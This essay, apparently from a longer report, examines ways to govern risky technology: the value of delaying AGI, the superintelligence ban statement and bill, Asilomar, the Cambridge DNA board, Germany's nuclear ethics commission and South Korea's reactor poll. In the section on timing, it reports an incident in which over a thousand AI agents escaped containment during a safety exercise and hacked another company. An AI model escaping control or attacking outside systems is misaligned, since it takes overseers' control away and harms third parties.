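| A tenth | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| A half | 12.5% | 22.2% |

The result depends even more on the probability of disaster, which people disagree about. At 1%, building now is worth 91. Waiting is worth at most 89.1 if it reduces all values by a tenth, so the society should build at once even if research were certain to reveal the truth. At 20%, building now is worth −80, and the society should not build without better information, however long that takes. The argument for waiting therefore won't settle a dispute between someone who thinks AGI is almost certainly safe and someone who thinks it probably isn't. It is most useful to people in between, who might otherwise think that a positive expected value is reason enough to build.

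The value of waiting also depends on what happens during the delay. If nobody does the research, q is close to zero and the delay is a pure loss. If another country builds the technology in the meantime, waiting does not keep the choice open.

### Reasons not to wait

About 60 million people die every year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths. The example includes this loss in the fraction by which delay reduces the benefit, but that fraction is an average over people affected very differently. A ten-year delay matters little to a future patient but is fatal to someone who would otherwise have been saved in its fifth year. The simplest version of the argument also leaves out the fact that these losses are irreversible.

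A temporary ban can also become permanent. Agencies grow up to enforce it, investors and engineers move to other fields, and politicians find that lifting it wins few votes. If there is an even chance that a society would never lift the ban, whatever it learned, the value of waiting in the example falls by half, and q must exceed about 15% instead of 1.4%. Sweden's experience supports part of this worry, because its nuclear industry proved harder to restart than its policy was to change. The 1988 plan for "irrevocable" closures lasted about two years. The government lifted the ban on new reactors in 2009 and at first refused to subsidise them. If the current project keeps to its schedule, a new reactor will start about 25 years after the ban ended, with the state as majority owner.

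People may also favour waiting simply because they prefer whatever already exists. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for this bias. Under the test, someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing a quantity would be bad has to explain why the present level is the best one. Their main example was human intelligence. People who object to raising it by medical means seldom want to lower it either, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the ideal level.

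They added a second version for people who answer that change itself is risky. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before it appeared. If nobody would want to add something to the water to stop that, the original objection to greater intelligence was probably just attachment to the status quo.

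Applied to AI, the test challenges both sides. Someone who opposes a slowdown but would also dislike faster development has to explain why companies have found the right speed. Someone who wants to wait can ask whether they would vote to abolish AGI if it had existed safely for a generation. If they would not, they object to the risk of getting there, not to AGI itself. That is a good objection, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a transition can justify keeping things as they are. Option value is one such reason to favor waiting, because a society can correct a mistaken wait more easily than a mistaken decision to build, whichever is the status quo.

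### Conditions without a judge

The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence in effect proposes changing the default. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched it as the Statement on Superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". The signers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

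No one is assigned to judge whether either condition, scientific consensus or public buy-in, has been met. Scientists could disagree about whether 90% agreement is a consensus and about who counts as a scientist for this purpose. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or a favorable opinion poll, and the public could be American or worldwide. Scientists who debated editing human embryos called for "broad societal consensus" and left much the same questions open.

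The institute's own poll shows how easily people can read too much into such a measure. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. But people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or wanted a regulated race. The 64% figure is better evidence and suggests that buy-in was missing at the time, but it doesn't show how much support would be enough to lift the ban.

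Signers also disagree about what the statement means. The text calls for a prohibition, but Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, takes it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

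Mowshowitz also describes a dispute about whether this vagueness matters. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump administration, argued that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, because enforcing it might take a global body with enormous power. He would have kept quiet about a statement that said "never", but he objected to the condition "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

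Tegmark is right about petitions, whose purpose is to show that many people share a concern. A law or a ballot question also needs a date and a judge, as shown by Sweden's experience of putting a shared aspiration to voters without either. Ball's point about research also bears on the value of waiting, because a ban that stopped safety research too would lower q and so remove the main reason to wait.

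The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill in the US Congress, quotes both of the statement's conditions. Part of the bill's own definition is much easier to check than those conditions. It covers facilities with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or high-performance server racks. An inspector could check these features quickly, but power consumption is only loosely related to whether an AI system is dangerous.

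### A ban on what?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the same difficulty with its target. Early that month, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, presented it as a law against "machines humans cannot control". But the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. That definition would also cover AGI, which might be perfectly controllable.

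The version that Sanders and Casar introduced is narrower on this point. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. But it also bans "precursors". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their press release, the sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, Reason argues, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use, and people who broke the ban recklessly, not just deliberately,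 could face criminal penalties.

This criticism seems right about the text, but some precursor is hard to avoid. A ban on systems that can overthrow humanity would be useless if inspectors could identify one only by waiting for it to try. Lawmakers have to choose an earlier sign that inspectors can observe, and any such sign will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. They should say openly where they have drawn the line, because a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not support a ban on the model that helps with their work. An election fought on the bill's title would not show which of these bans the public had approved.

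Under the bill, AI development would stay restricted if Congress did nothing further. The ban on superintelligence would last until Congress repealed it. A separate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, or Congress refused to fund it, the pause could last for years without any vote on AI. At present, development continues unless Congress acts, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives the bill long odds in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

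### Whether the moment has passed

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, a vote on whether to build AGI would take place after AGI had been built.

Brockman's statement is not easy to dismiss, although his company benefits when people believe such things, and whether a system matches people across most cognitive tasks depends on which tasks one counts. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. At the least, nobody should design a procedure on the assumption that AGI is still distant.

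Sweden was in a similar position in 1980. Six reactors were already running, and even the strictest option allowed ten years to close them. What companies had already built limited voters' realistic choices, but the vote still mattered because six more reactors were waiting. The Three Mile Island accident led to the referendum and set its timing. Sanders's announcement also cited an incident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. A question written in the months after an accident is likely to concern that accident and may miss a greater danger.

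Building AGI also happens in stages. A company trains a model, uses it internally, lets it do research on its successor, sells access to it, and perhaps publishes it for anyone to copy. Governments and employers then decide how much authority to give it. A company can withdraw a model if it has only sold access, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The irreversible effects that worry Lazar and Pascal come mostly from the last stage, when institutions hand over their decisions. Much of that has not happened yet, and option value depends only on the steps that remain.

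Even if it is too late to decide whether to build AGI, the public could still decide on the next irreversible step. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Whether to allow recursive self-improvement is a narrower question than whether AGI should exist, and a more useful one to vote on, but the term would need a definition. The current bill uses it once without defining it. Someone would also have to establish how much AI systems already contribute to building their successors, and AI companies currently hold most of that evidence.

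## Expert commissions and scientists' meetings

To learn how dangerous a new technology is, a government usually has to ask the people developing it, who know the most about it and often have the most to lose from a ban. Molecular biologists were in this position in the early 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species and then asked one another to stop.

### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health.

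Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier method, based on an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. When Boyer described it at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. They published their letter that July.

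Berg's group asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The group also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The conditions for ending the pause were as vague as those in the 2025 superintelligence statement, but the meeting could at least judge whether scientists had met them.

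The moratorium was voluntary, and many scientists protested. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone still observed it. This claim can only cover research done in the open, since nobody was inspecting secret laboratories.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, roughly 90 of them from the United States and the rest from twelve other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg had the final say on invitations. Sixteen journalists could attend on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

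David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*) and biological warfare. He said that the new technique was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). One of the conference's working groups wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out.

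The scientists spent most of their time on accidents. The principle they settled on, set out by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They defined four levels:

| Estimated risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
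| Low | New organisms that probably won't be more harmful or behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms that might cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, microbes with a weakened ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that might cause severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, microbes that tests have shown can grow only in the laboratory |

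Weakened microbes made agreement possible. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for building bacteria and viruses that would die if they escaped, so that safety would not depend entirely on physical barriers and careful staff. Some experiments were still off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

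Nobody had much data for assigning experiments to containment levels. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and Fredrickson points out that the missing data would have come from the experiments that looked most dangerous.

On the last morning the organisers presented a statement that they had spent the night writing. The participants approved it by noon, with four or five voting against. Cohen, who was one of them, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and on 23 June 1976 the NIH released full guidelines.

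### What the scientists got right and what they left out

The interim rules came seven months after the letter, much faster than most legislatures manage. The scientists also knew which experiments to worry about, and they had a reason to obey rules they had written themselves. Fear of outsiders helped too. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told them about negligence suits and workplace regulators, after which, in Fredrickson's account, they were more determined to show they could finish what they had begun.

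Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. This safety record is weaker evidence for Asilomar than it seems, because it would look the same if the experiments had never been dangerous, and Berg reports that most scientists had come to think so. James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

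A better defence is that the scientists set strict rules when they knew little and relaxed them as they learned more, substantially from the end of 1978. The pause was short, and they used it to design safer bacteria. Given the option value discussed in the previous section, this caution could have been worthwhile even though the danger turned out to be small.

The main objection is that the scientists were judging their own work, and some of them had commercial as well as academic interests in it. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed the letter. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application before Asilomar but that most researchers in the field did not. Robert Helling, one of Cohen's co-authors, asked him about it at the meeting and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen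 said he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow the safety rules.

Commercial pressure strained those rules. In 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing other laboratories to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the breach but kept working with the clones for a while before destroying them. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded research.

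Critics were also missing from the meeting. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. Jonathan King, a member of the group, thought having "one left guy" among 150 people would have been a set-up, so an invitation might not have solved the problem.

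Leaving weapons off Asilomar's agenda is easier to defend than leaving off commerce or human genetic engineering, because governments were already dealing with weapons elsewhere. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. But the treaty did not settle the problem of weapons. At the end of Asilomar, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union had by then already started a programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

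### Nine residents of Cambridge

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled their city hall for a hearing on the same research. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at P3, the third of the NIH's four containment levels. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with the university, warned of a creation that might turn on its creator. At a second meeting, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

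The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two designs. A board of supporters, opponents and neutral members would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. A board of biologists would be no better, because the dispute was among biologists and he would struggle to find any without a fixed opinion. He instead chose residents from different parts of the city, none of them research scientists, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

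The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* by nine votes to none, and even Vellucci voted for it.

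The ordinance required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria that met a certified standard. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any had colonised their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community. The city banned more hazardous experiments, and it could fine violators $200 a day or close them down. The rules applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, including private ones, which the NIH guidelines did not cover.

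This was a considerable achievement for nine people who mostly had no training in the subject. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who took opposite sides on the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. The scientists had already reached similar conclusions about safety, but the residents added some sensible precautions and had no research careers that depended on the answer. Their advice went to an elected council, which had earlier split 5 to 4 and then voted 9 to 0.

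The residents, however, answered only the question Sullivan had asked them, which was whether the research might harm public health in the city. The geneticist George Church, who worked in one of the Harvard laboratories at the time, says that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism. Replacing scientists with lay people therefore won't bring back a subject that the terms of reference exclude. People across the river in Boston also could not vote for the Cambridge council, although an escaped bacterium would have reached them just as easily.

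### Germany's ethics commission

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government temporarily shut the oldest ones and asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, examined how well each plant would withstand earthquakes, floods, power failures and aircraft crashes. It found weaknesses, especially against aircraft, but did not conclude that every reactor had to close. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply considered whether the country should keep using nuclear power.

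The Ethics Commission worked from 4 April to 28 May. It had 17 members, none of whom ran a company that operated reactors. Its chairmen were Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, an engineer who headed the German Research Foundation. Other members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, the head of the chemical company BASF and the leader of the miners' and chemical workers' union.

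*Germany's energy transition* (2011), the report of the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, describes a disagreement among the commission's members about the nature of nuclear risk. Some held a "categorical" view. They thought that a nuclear disaster can't be weighed against benefits because it has no limits in space or time, so it is a mistake to multiply its damage by its small probability. They argued that such a disaster is something "no one is authorised to ask of other people". Others held the "relativising" view that every source of energy is dangerous and a country should compare them all, taking probabilities into account.

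The two camps agreed on what to do without settling this disagreement. Both could accept that Germany should close its reactors as soon as it could replace them with something less risky, and the commission thought this possible within ten years. It recommended that the 8.5 gigawatts of capacity already offline should stay off permanently, and that an independent representative in parliament should check progress every year and help decide which reactors could close next.

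But the ethics panel's agreement depended on a technical claim, that the replacements would be safer. The commission said that almost all scientific studies found lower health and environmental risks from renewable energy and efficiency than from nuclear power. It was less confident about fossil fuels, which it also counted among the alternatives. Coal smoke kills people even when a power station is working properly, so someone who took the relativising view and expected Germany to burn more coal could reasonably have voted the other way.

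### Who made the decision?

The commission could only advise, like the US bioethics commissions that reported on human cloning. Parliament had the authority to decide, as the Kalkar judges had held, and it approved the phase-out by a large majority a month after the report. It set a final date for each reactor, the last at the end of 2022, whereas the commission had wanted annual reviews to guide the closures. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut Germany's gas supply, parliament let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

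The dates suggest that the commission had less influence on the coalition than *A new energy era begins* (2012) implies. The article, published on *Deutschland.de*, a website that presents Germany to foreigners, says the coalition followed the commission's recommendation. But the oldest reactors were off before the commission first met, and Bellona (2011), an environmental group, reported that the government floated an exit by 2022 about a week before Merkel accepted the findings. The commission itself remarked that for many Germans the question was no longer whether to exit but how soon.

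None of this proves that the decision was final. Drafts were circulating, and The Local's *Commission sees nuclear exit within decade* (2011) quoted one before the commission's last meeting, so ministers may have been reacting to what they knew it would recommend. The commission, whose members included a cardinal and a chemicals executive, could also have badly embarrassed the government by defending nuclear power. Most likely, Merkel had already decided to abandon nuclear power, and the commission supplied reasons and helped with the timetable. That is a legitimate use of a commission, since a government that reverses its policy within a year owes people an explanation, provided it doesn't pretend that the 17 appointed members made the choice.

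### How likely, and how much to accept

At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, scientists discussed the danger of working with viruses that might cause cancer. Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people died, this might be a small loss compared with the number who might be saved. Watson replied that he could not accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have nothing to do with the work and would certainly not share in the fame of finding the cause of cancer.

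More research on viruses would not have resolved the disagreement between Black and Watson, because they could have agreed on the probability of every accident and still differed about whether anyone may impose the risk on strangers. Experts can say how likely a harm is, but their expertise does not entitle them to say how much risk other people must bear. The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 did both when they wrote that "most of the work" should proceed. In Cambridge, scientists testified about the danger and the council voted on whether to accept it.

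The division is harder to maintain when experts disagree about the probability itself. More than a year after Asilomar, molecular biologists who knew the same facts still disagreed about the danger. In *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), the Federation of American Scientists sorted them into three schools of thought. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) argued that values had entered the experts' estimates of risk and benefit as well as their conclusions about what to do.

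Suppose a parliament will accept a technology only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Half of its experts put the chance at 10% and half at 0.01%. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 5%, which would rule the technology out, but the geometric mean, another common way of combining estimates, is about 0.3%, which would allow it. Even though the experts reported honestly and parliament set the limit, whoever chooses the formula decides, perhaps without noticing, how much risk everyone will bear.

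Parliament could reduce this problem by choosing the formula before it sees the estimates. It could also ask the experts to report their disagreement in full, including what evidence would change each side's mind, instead of a single number. These steps don't help much if nobody has a sound basis for any number. The categorical members of the German commission argued that this was true of reactors, because engineers calculate the chance of an accident from assumptions such as the maximum height of a tsunami, and at Fukushima that assumption was wrong. Deciding how to act without a sound probability is no longer a technical matter.

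### Mirror life and the new panels on AI

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror organism would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The group asked scientists not to create a mirror organism unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe, but did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs.

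The scientists who asked that mirror bacteria not be built went further than Berg's group, which had asked for a pause, and they acted years before anyone was likely to be able to build the organism. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal. But nobody appointed them, and they can't bind a laboratory that disagrees. Their request was also relatively easy to grant, because no company had invested billions in mirror bacteria. Scientists who used the same method against AGI would face much stronger resistance.

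In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, and mirror life was one of the subjects. The organisers addressed some of the omissions of 1975 by putting biological weapons on the programme, along with AI, and inviting people from outside the laboratory sciences. The participants had no more authority than their predecessors, and the meeting produced appeals instead of rules. In 1975 an NIH committee had been ready to adopt the scientists' conclusions the next day, but much biotechnology now happens in companies and countries that no single funding agency controls.

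Expert bodies on AI have official but narrow mandates. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its advisory panel includes members nominated by governments and international organisations. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers might reduce them. Its mandate excludes policy recommendations, which keeps estimating a risk separate from deciding whether to accept it. The first full edition, in January 2025, described experts as deeply divided on the likelihood that people will lose control of AI. Governments still have to decide how to act despite that disagreement. The report also relies mainly on published evidence, while companies have unpublished information about their newest systems.

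In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The panel must summarize the research each year for a UN meeting on AI governance. This gives countries without large AI companies a source of evidence that such companies do not control. The panel cannot inspect laboratories, license models or tell governments what to do. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, similar to the exclusion Baltimore announced at Asilomar.

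## Citizens' assemblies

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, whereas the city manager of Cambridge chose the nine members of his review board himself, so residents had to trust that he had chosen fairly. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects such as abortion, drug policy and climate change.

### From the mandate to the reply

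An assembly's mandate comes from the authority that commissions it, which writes the question, sets a deadline, and should say beforehand what it will do with the answer. The wording of the question can repeat the problem with Sweden's ballot paper, because members asked how their country should phase out reactors cannot easily recommend keeping them.

The organisers then hold two lotteries. In the first, they contact thousands of people at random and ask who would be willing to take part. In the second, they draw members from the volunteers at random within groups defined by traits such as age, sex and region, so that the assembly matches the population on each trait. This matching, called stratification, protects small groups. A minority of 2% of the population should have three of 150 seats, but a simple draw would leave it with none about 5% of the time (0.98^150).

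The members read briefing papers, question experts and advocates, and talk in small groups with a facilitator who stops the most confident people from taking over. At the end they vote, often on recommendations they wrote themselves. The authority must then accept each recommendation or give public reasons for refusing it. In a deliberative poll, a variant developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, members answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion instead of writing anything together.

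### How much a sample can show

Suppose the members are a simple random sample of n people, and a share p of the public would support a proposal after the same deliberation. The 95% margin of error on the members' vote is then 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Near an even split, this is about 0.98/√n, or 8 percentage points for 150 members and 4.5 for 471. A 55% to 45% vote in an assembly of 150 therefore doesn't establish which side a majority of the informed public would take. Halving the margin takes four times as many members. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 from the whole world would have the same margin, about 3 points, as a sample of 1,000 from Ireland.

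The formula assumes that everyone selected by the lottery takes part, but most people decline. If 30% of a technology's supporters accept the invitation but only 20% of its opponents do, an evenly divided public will produce a pool of volunteers that favours the technology by 60 to 40. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias. Organisers can correct for it if they ask people's opinion of the technology before the second lottery, but they cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as trust in government or a liking for public meetings.

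### Two half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The reactors were already 28.8% complete, and the builders had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). On 19 June Moon announced that citizens would decide whether to finish them. Work stopped in July, and a nine-member committee had from 24 July to 20 October to organise a deliberative poll.

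The committee telephoned 20,006 people. Between 5,000 and 6,000 were willing to take part (accounts differ), and the committee drew 500 of them to match the larger group by sex, age and opinion of the reactors. On 16 September, 478 people came to an orientation, and 471 stayed to the end of the process.

According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation, the committee tried to keep the evidence fair. Members received a 70-page book in which the committee explained the process and the history of nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. Half of the copies had those two chapters in reverse order. A panel of experts checked the numbers but not the arguments. The evidence also included eleven video lectures, five from each side and one on the procedure.

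The members met in Cheonan from 13 to 15 October. In each of four sessions they heard both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and returned with one question per group for each side. A speaker had two minutes to answer, the opponent two minutes to rebut, and the speaker one more minute to reply.

*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) compares the members' answers on the first and last days:

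| Opinion before the forum | Halt afterwards | Resume afterwards | Still unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt construction | 147 | 3 | 3 | 153 |
| Resume construction | 8 | 198 | 3 | 209 |
| Undecided | 36 | 64 | 9 | 109 |
| Total | 191 | 265 | 15 | 471 |

Only eleven people changed sides during the three days, and eight of those turned against the reactors. The margin for resuming construction grew because the undecided members mostly decided in favour. When everyone finally had to choose, 275 people (58.4%) wanted to resume construction and 196 wanted to stop it, according to *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018). The committee reported 59.5% for resuming, presumably after weighting the answers to match the population.

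Opinion had also moved before the forum. Kim Ji-hyung, who headed the committee, said that support for construction rose through the successive surveys, especially among people in their twenties and thirties. But it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the deliberation, because Korean television was broadcasting debates about the reactors at the same time. Fishkin, in *Why deliberative polling?*, had recommended interviewing a control group from the original 20,000, but the 2021 study had none. According to *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020), learning deepened the political divide.

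### A promise kept

The members also answered a question about the future of nuclear power, and 53.2% wanted the country to rely on it less, while 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. Relying on it less was clearly the most popular option, but the sample can't show that a majority of Koreans would have chosen it. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) gives the margin of error as 3.5 points, and the simple formula gives 4.5, probably because it ignores the stratifying by opinion. With either margin, support could have been just under half. The 59.5% for finishing the reactors exceeds half by much more than either margin.

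Moon had said that his government would follow the result "no matter what". *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) stresses that this committed him to obey the citizens, not just consult them. He followed the recommendation and asked the people who had supported his election pledge to accept it too (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*). He kept his plan to build no further reactors, but his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, later reversed it. The three-month pause cost about 100 billion won.

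Some of Moon's supporters thought he should never have asked. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argues that voters had already given him a mandate to stop the reactors, and that he passed his responsibility to 471 strangers. The critic also blames the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of finishing something because of what one has already spent on it. Some members may have made this mistake, but a reactor that is 29% built also costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, which is a good reason to treat it differently. The critic calls it contradictory to finish two reactors while supporting a phase-out, but the two positions are consistent if no more reactors are built afterward.

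The complaints about time are more convincing. Groups of ten had an hour, or six minutes per person, and spent part of it agreeing on their question. The organisers rejected a proposal for a second round of meetings because of the ten-day Chuseok holiday. The reactors would run until 2082, so the organisers could have waited another month.

Kim and Yim conclude that members gave too much weight to what they had heard last. In the last survey, many members wrote that the government should protect or compensate people living near the reactors, although the lectures and debates had barely touched on this. Shortly before the survey, an opponent of the reactors had spoken movingly about residents near another plant. Kim and Yim may be right, but the survey also asked what the government should do if construction stopped, and compensation is a natural answer to that question.

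A lottery cannot settle who should be eligible for it. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) objects that the country's 471-member citizens' assembly neglected local residents. Ulsan, the nearest big city, has about 2% of South Korea's population, so a proportional lottery gives it about ten seats. Three years later, a committee considering more spent-fuel storage at the Wolseong plant drew all 145 of its members from the surrounding city of Gyeongju. They approved the storage by 118 votes to 16, with 11 undecided, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*. Anti-nuclear groups called the result invalid because the committee excluded people from nearby Ulsan.

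Deliberation does not always increase support for nuclear power. In 2012, the year after Fukushima, Japan's government held a deliberative poll on how much nuclear power the country should have in 2030. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that support for having no nuclear power rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants received the briefing materials, and to 46.7% after the forum. The opposite results in Japan and South Korea are some evidence that the format itself does not favour one side, although either country's materials could still have been biased.

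### What governments do with the answer

An assembly's influence depends heavily on what the authority promised and how easily it could avoid keeping the promise.

| Assembly | What the authority promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017, on two reactors | To comply | The government resumed construction |
| Ireland, 2016–17, on abortion | To consider the report in parliament | A referendum in 2018 agreed with the assembly |
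| British Columbia, 2004, on voting rules | To hold a referendum | 57.7% voted yes, but the threshold was 60% |
| France, 2019–20, on climate | To pass on the proposals "without filter" | The president rejected some, and parliament weakened others |

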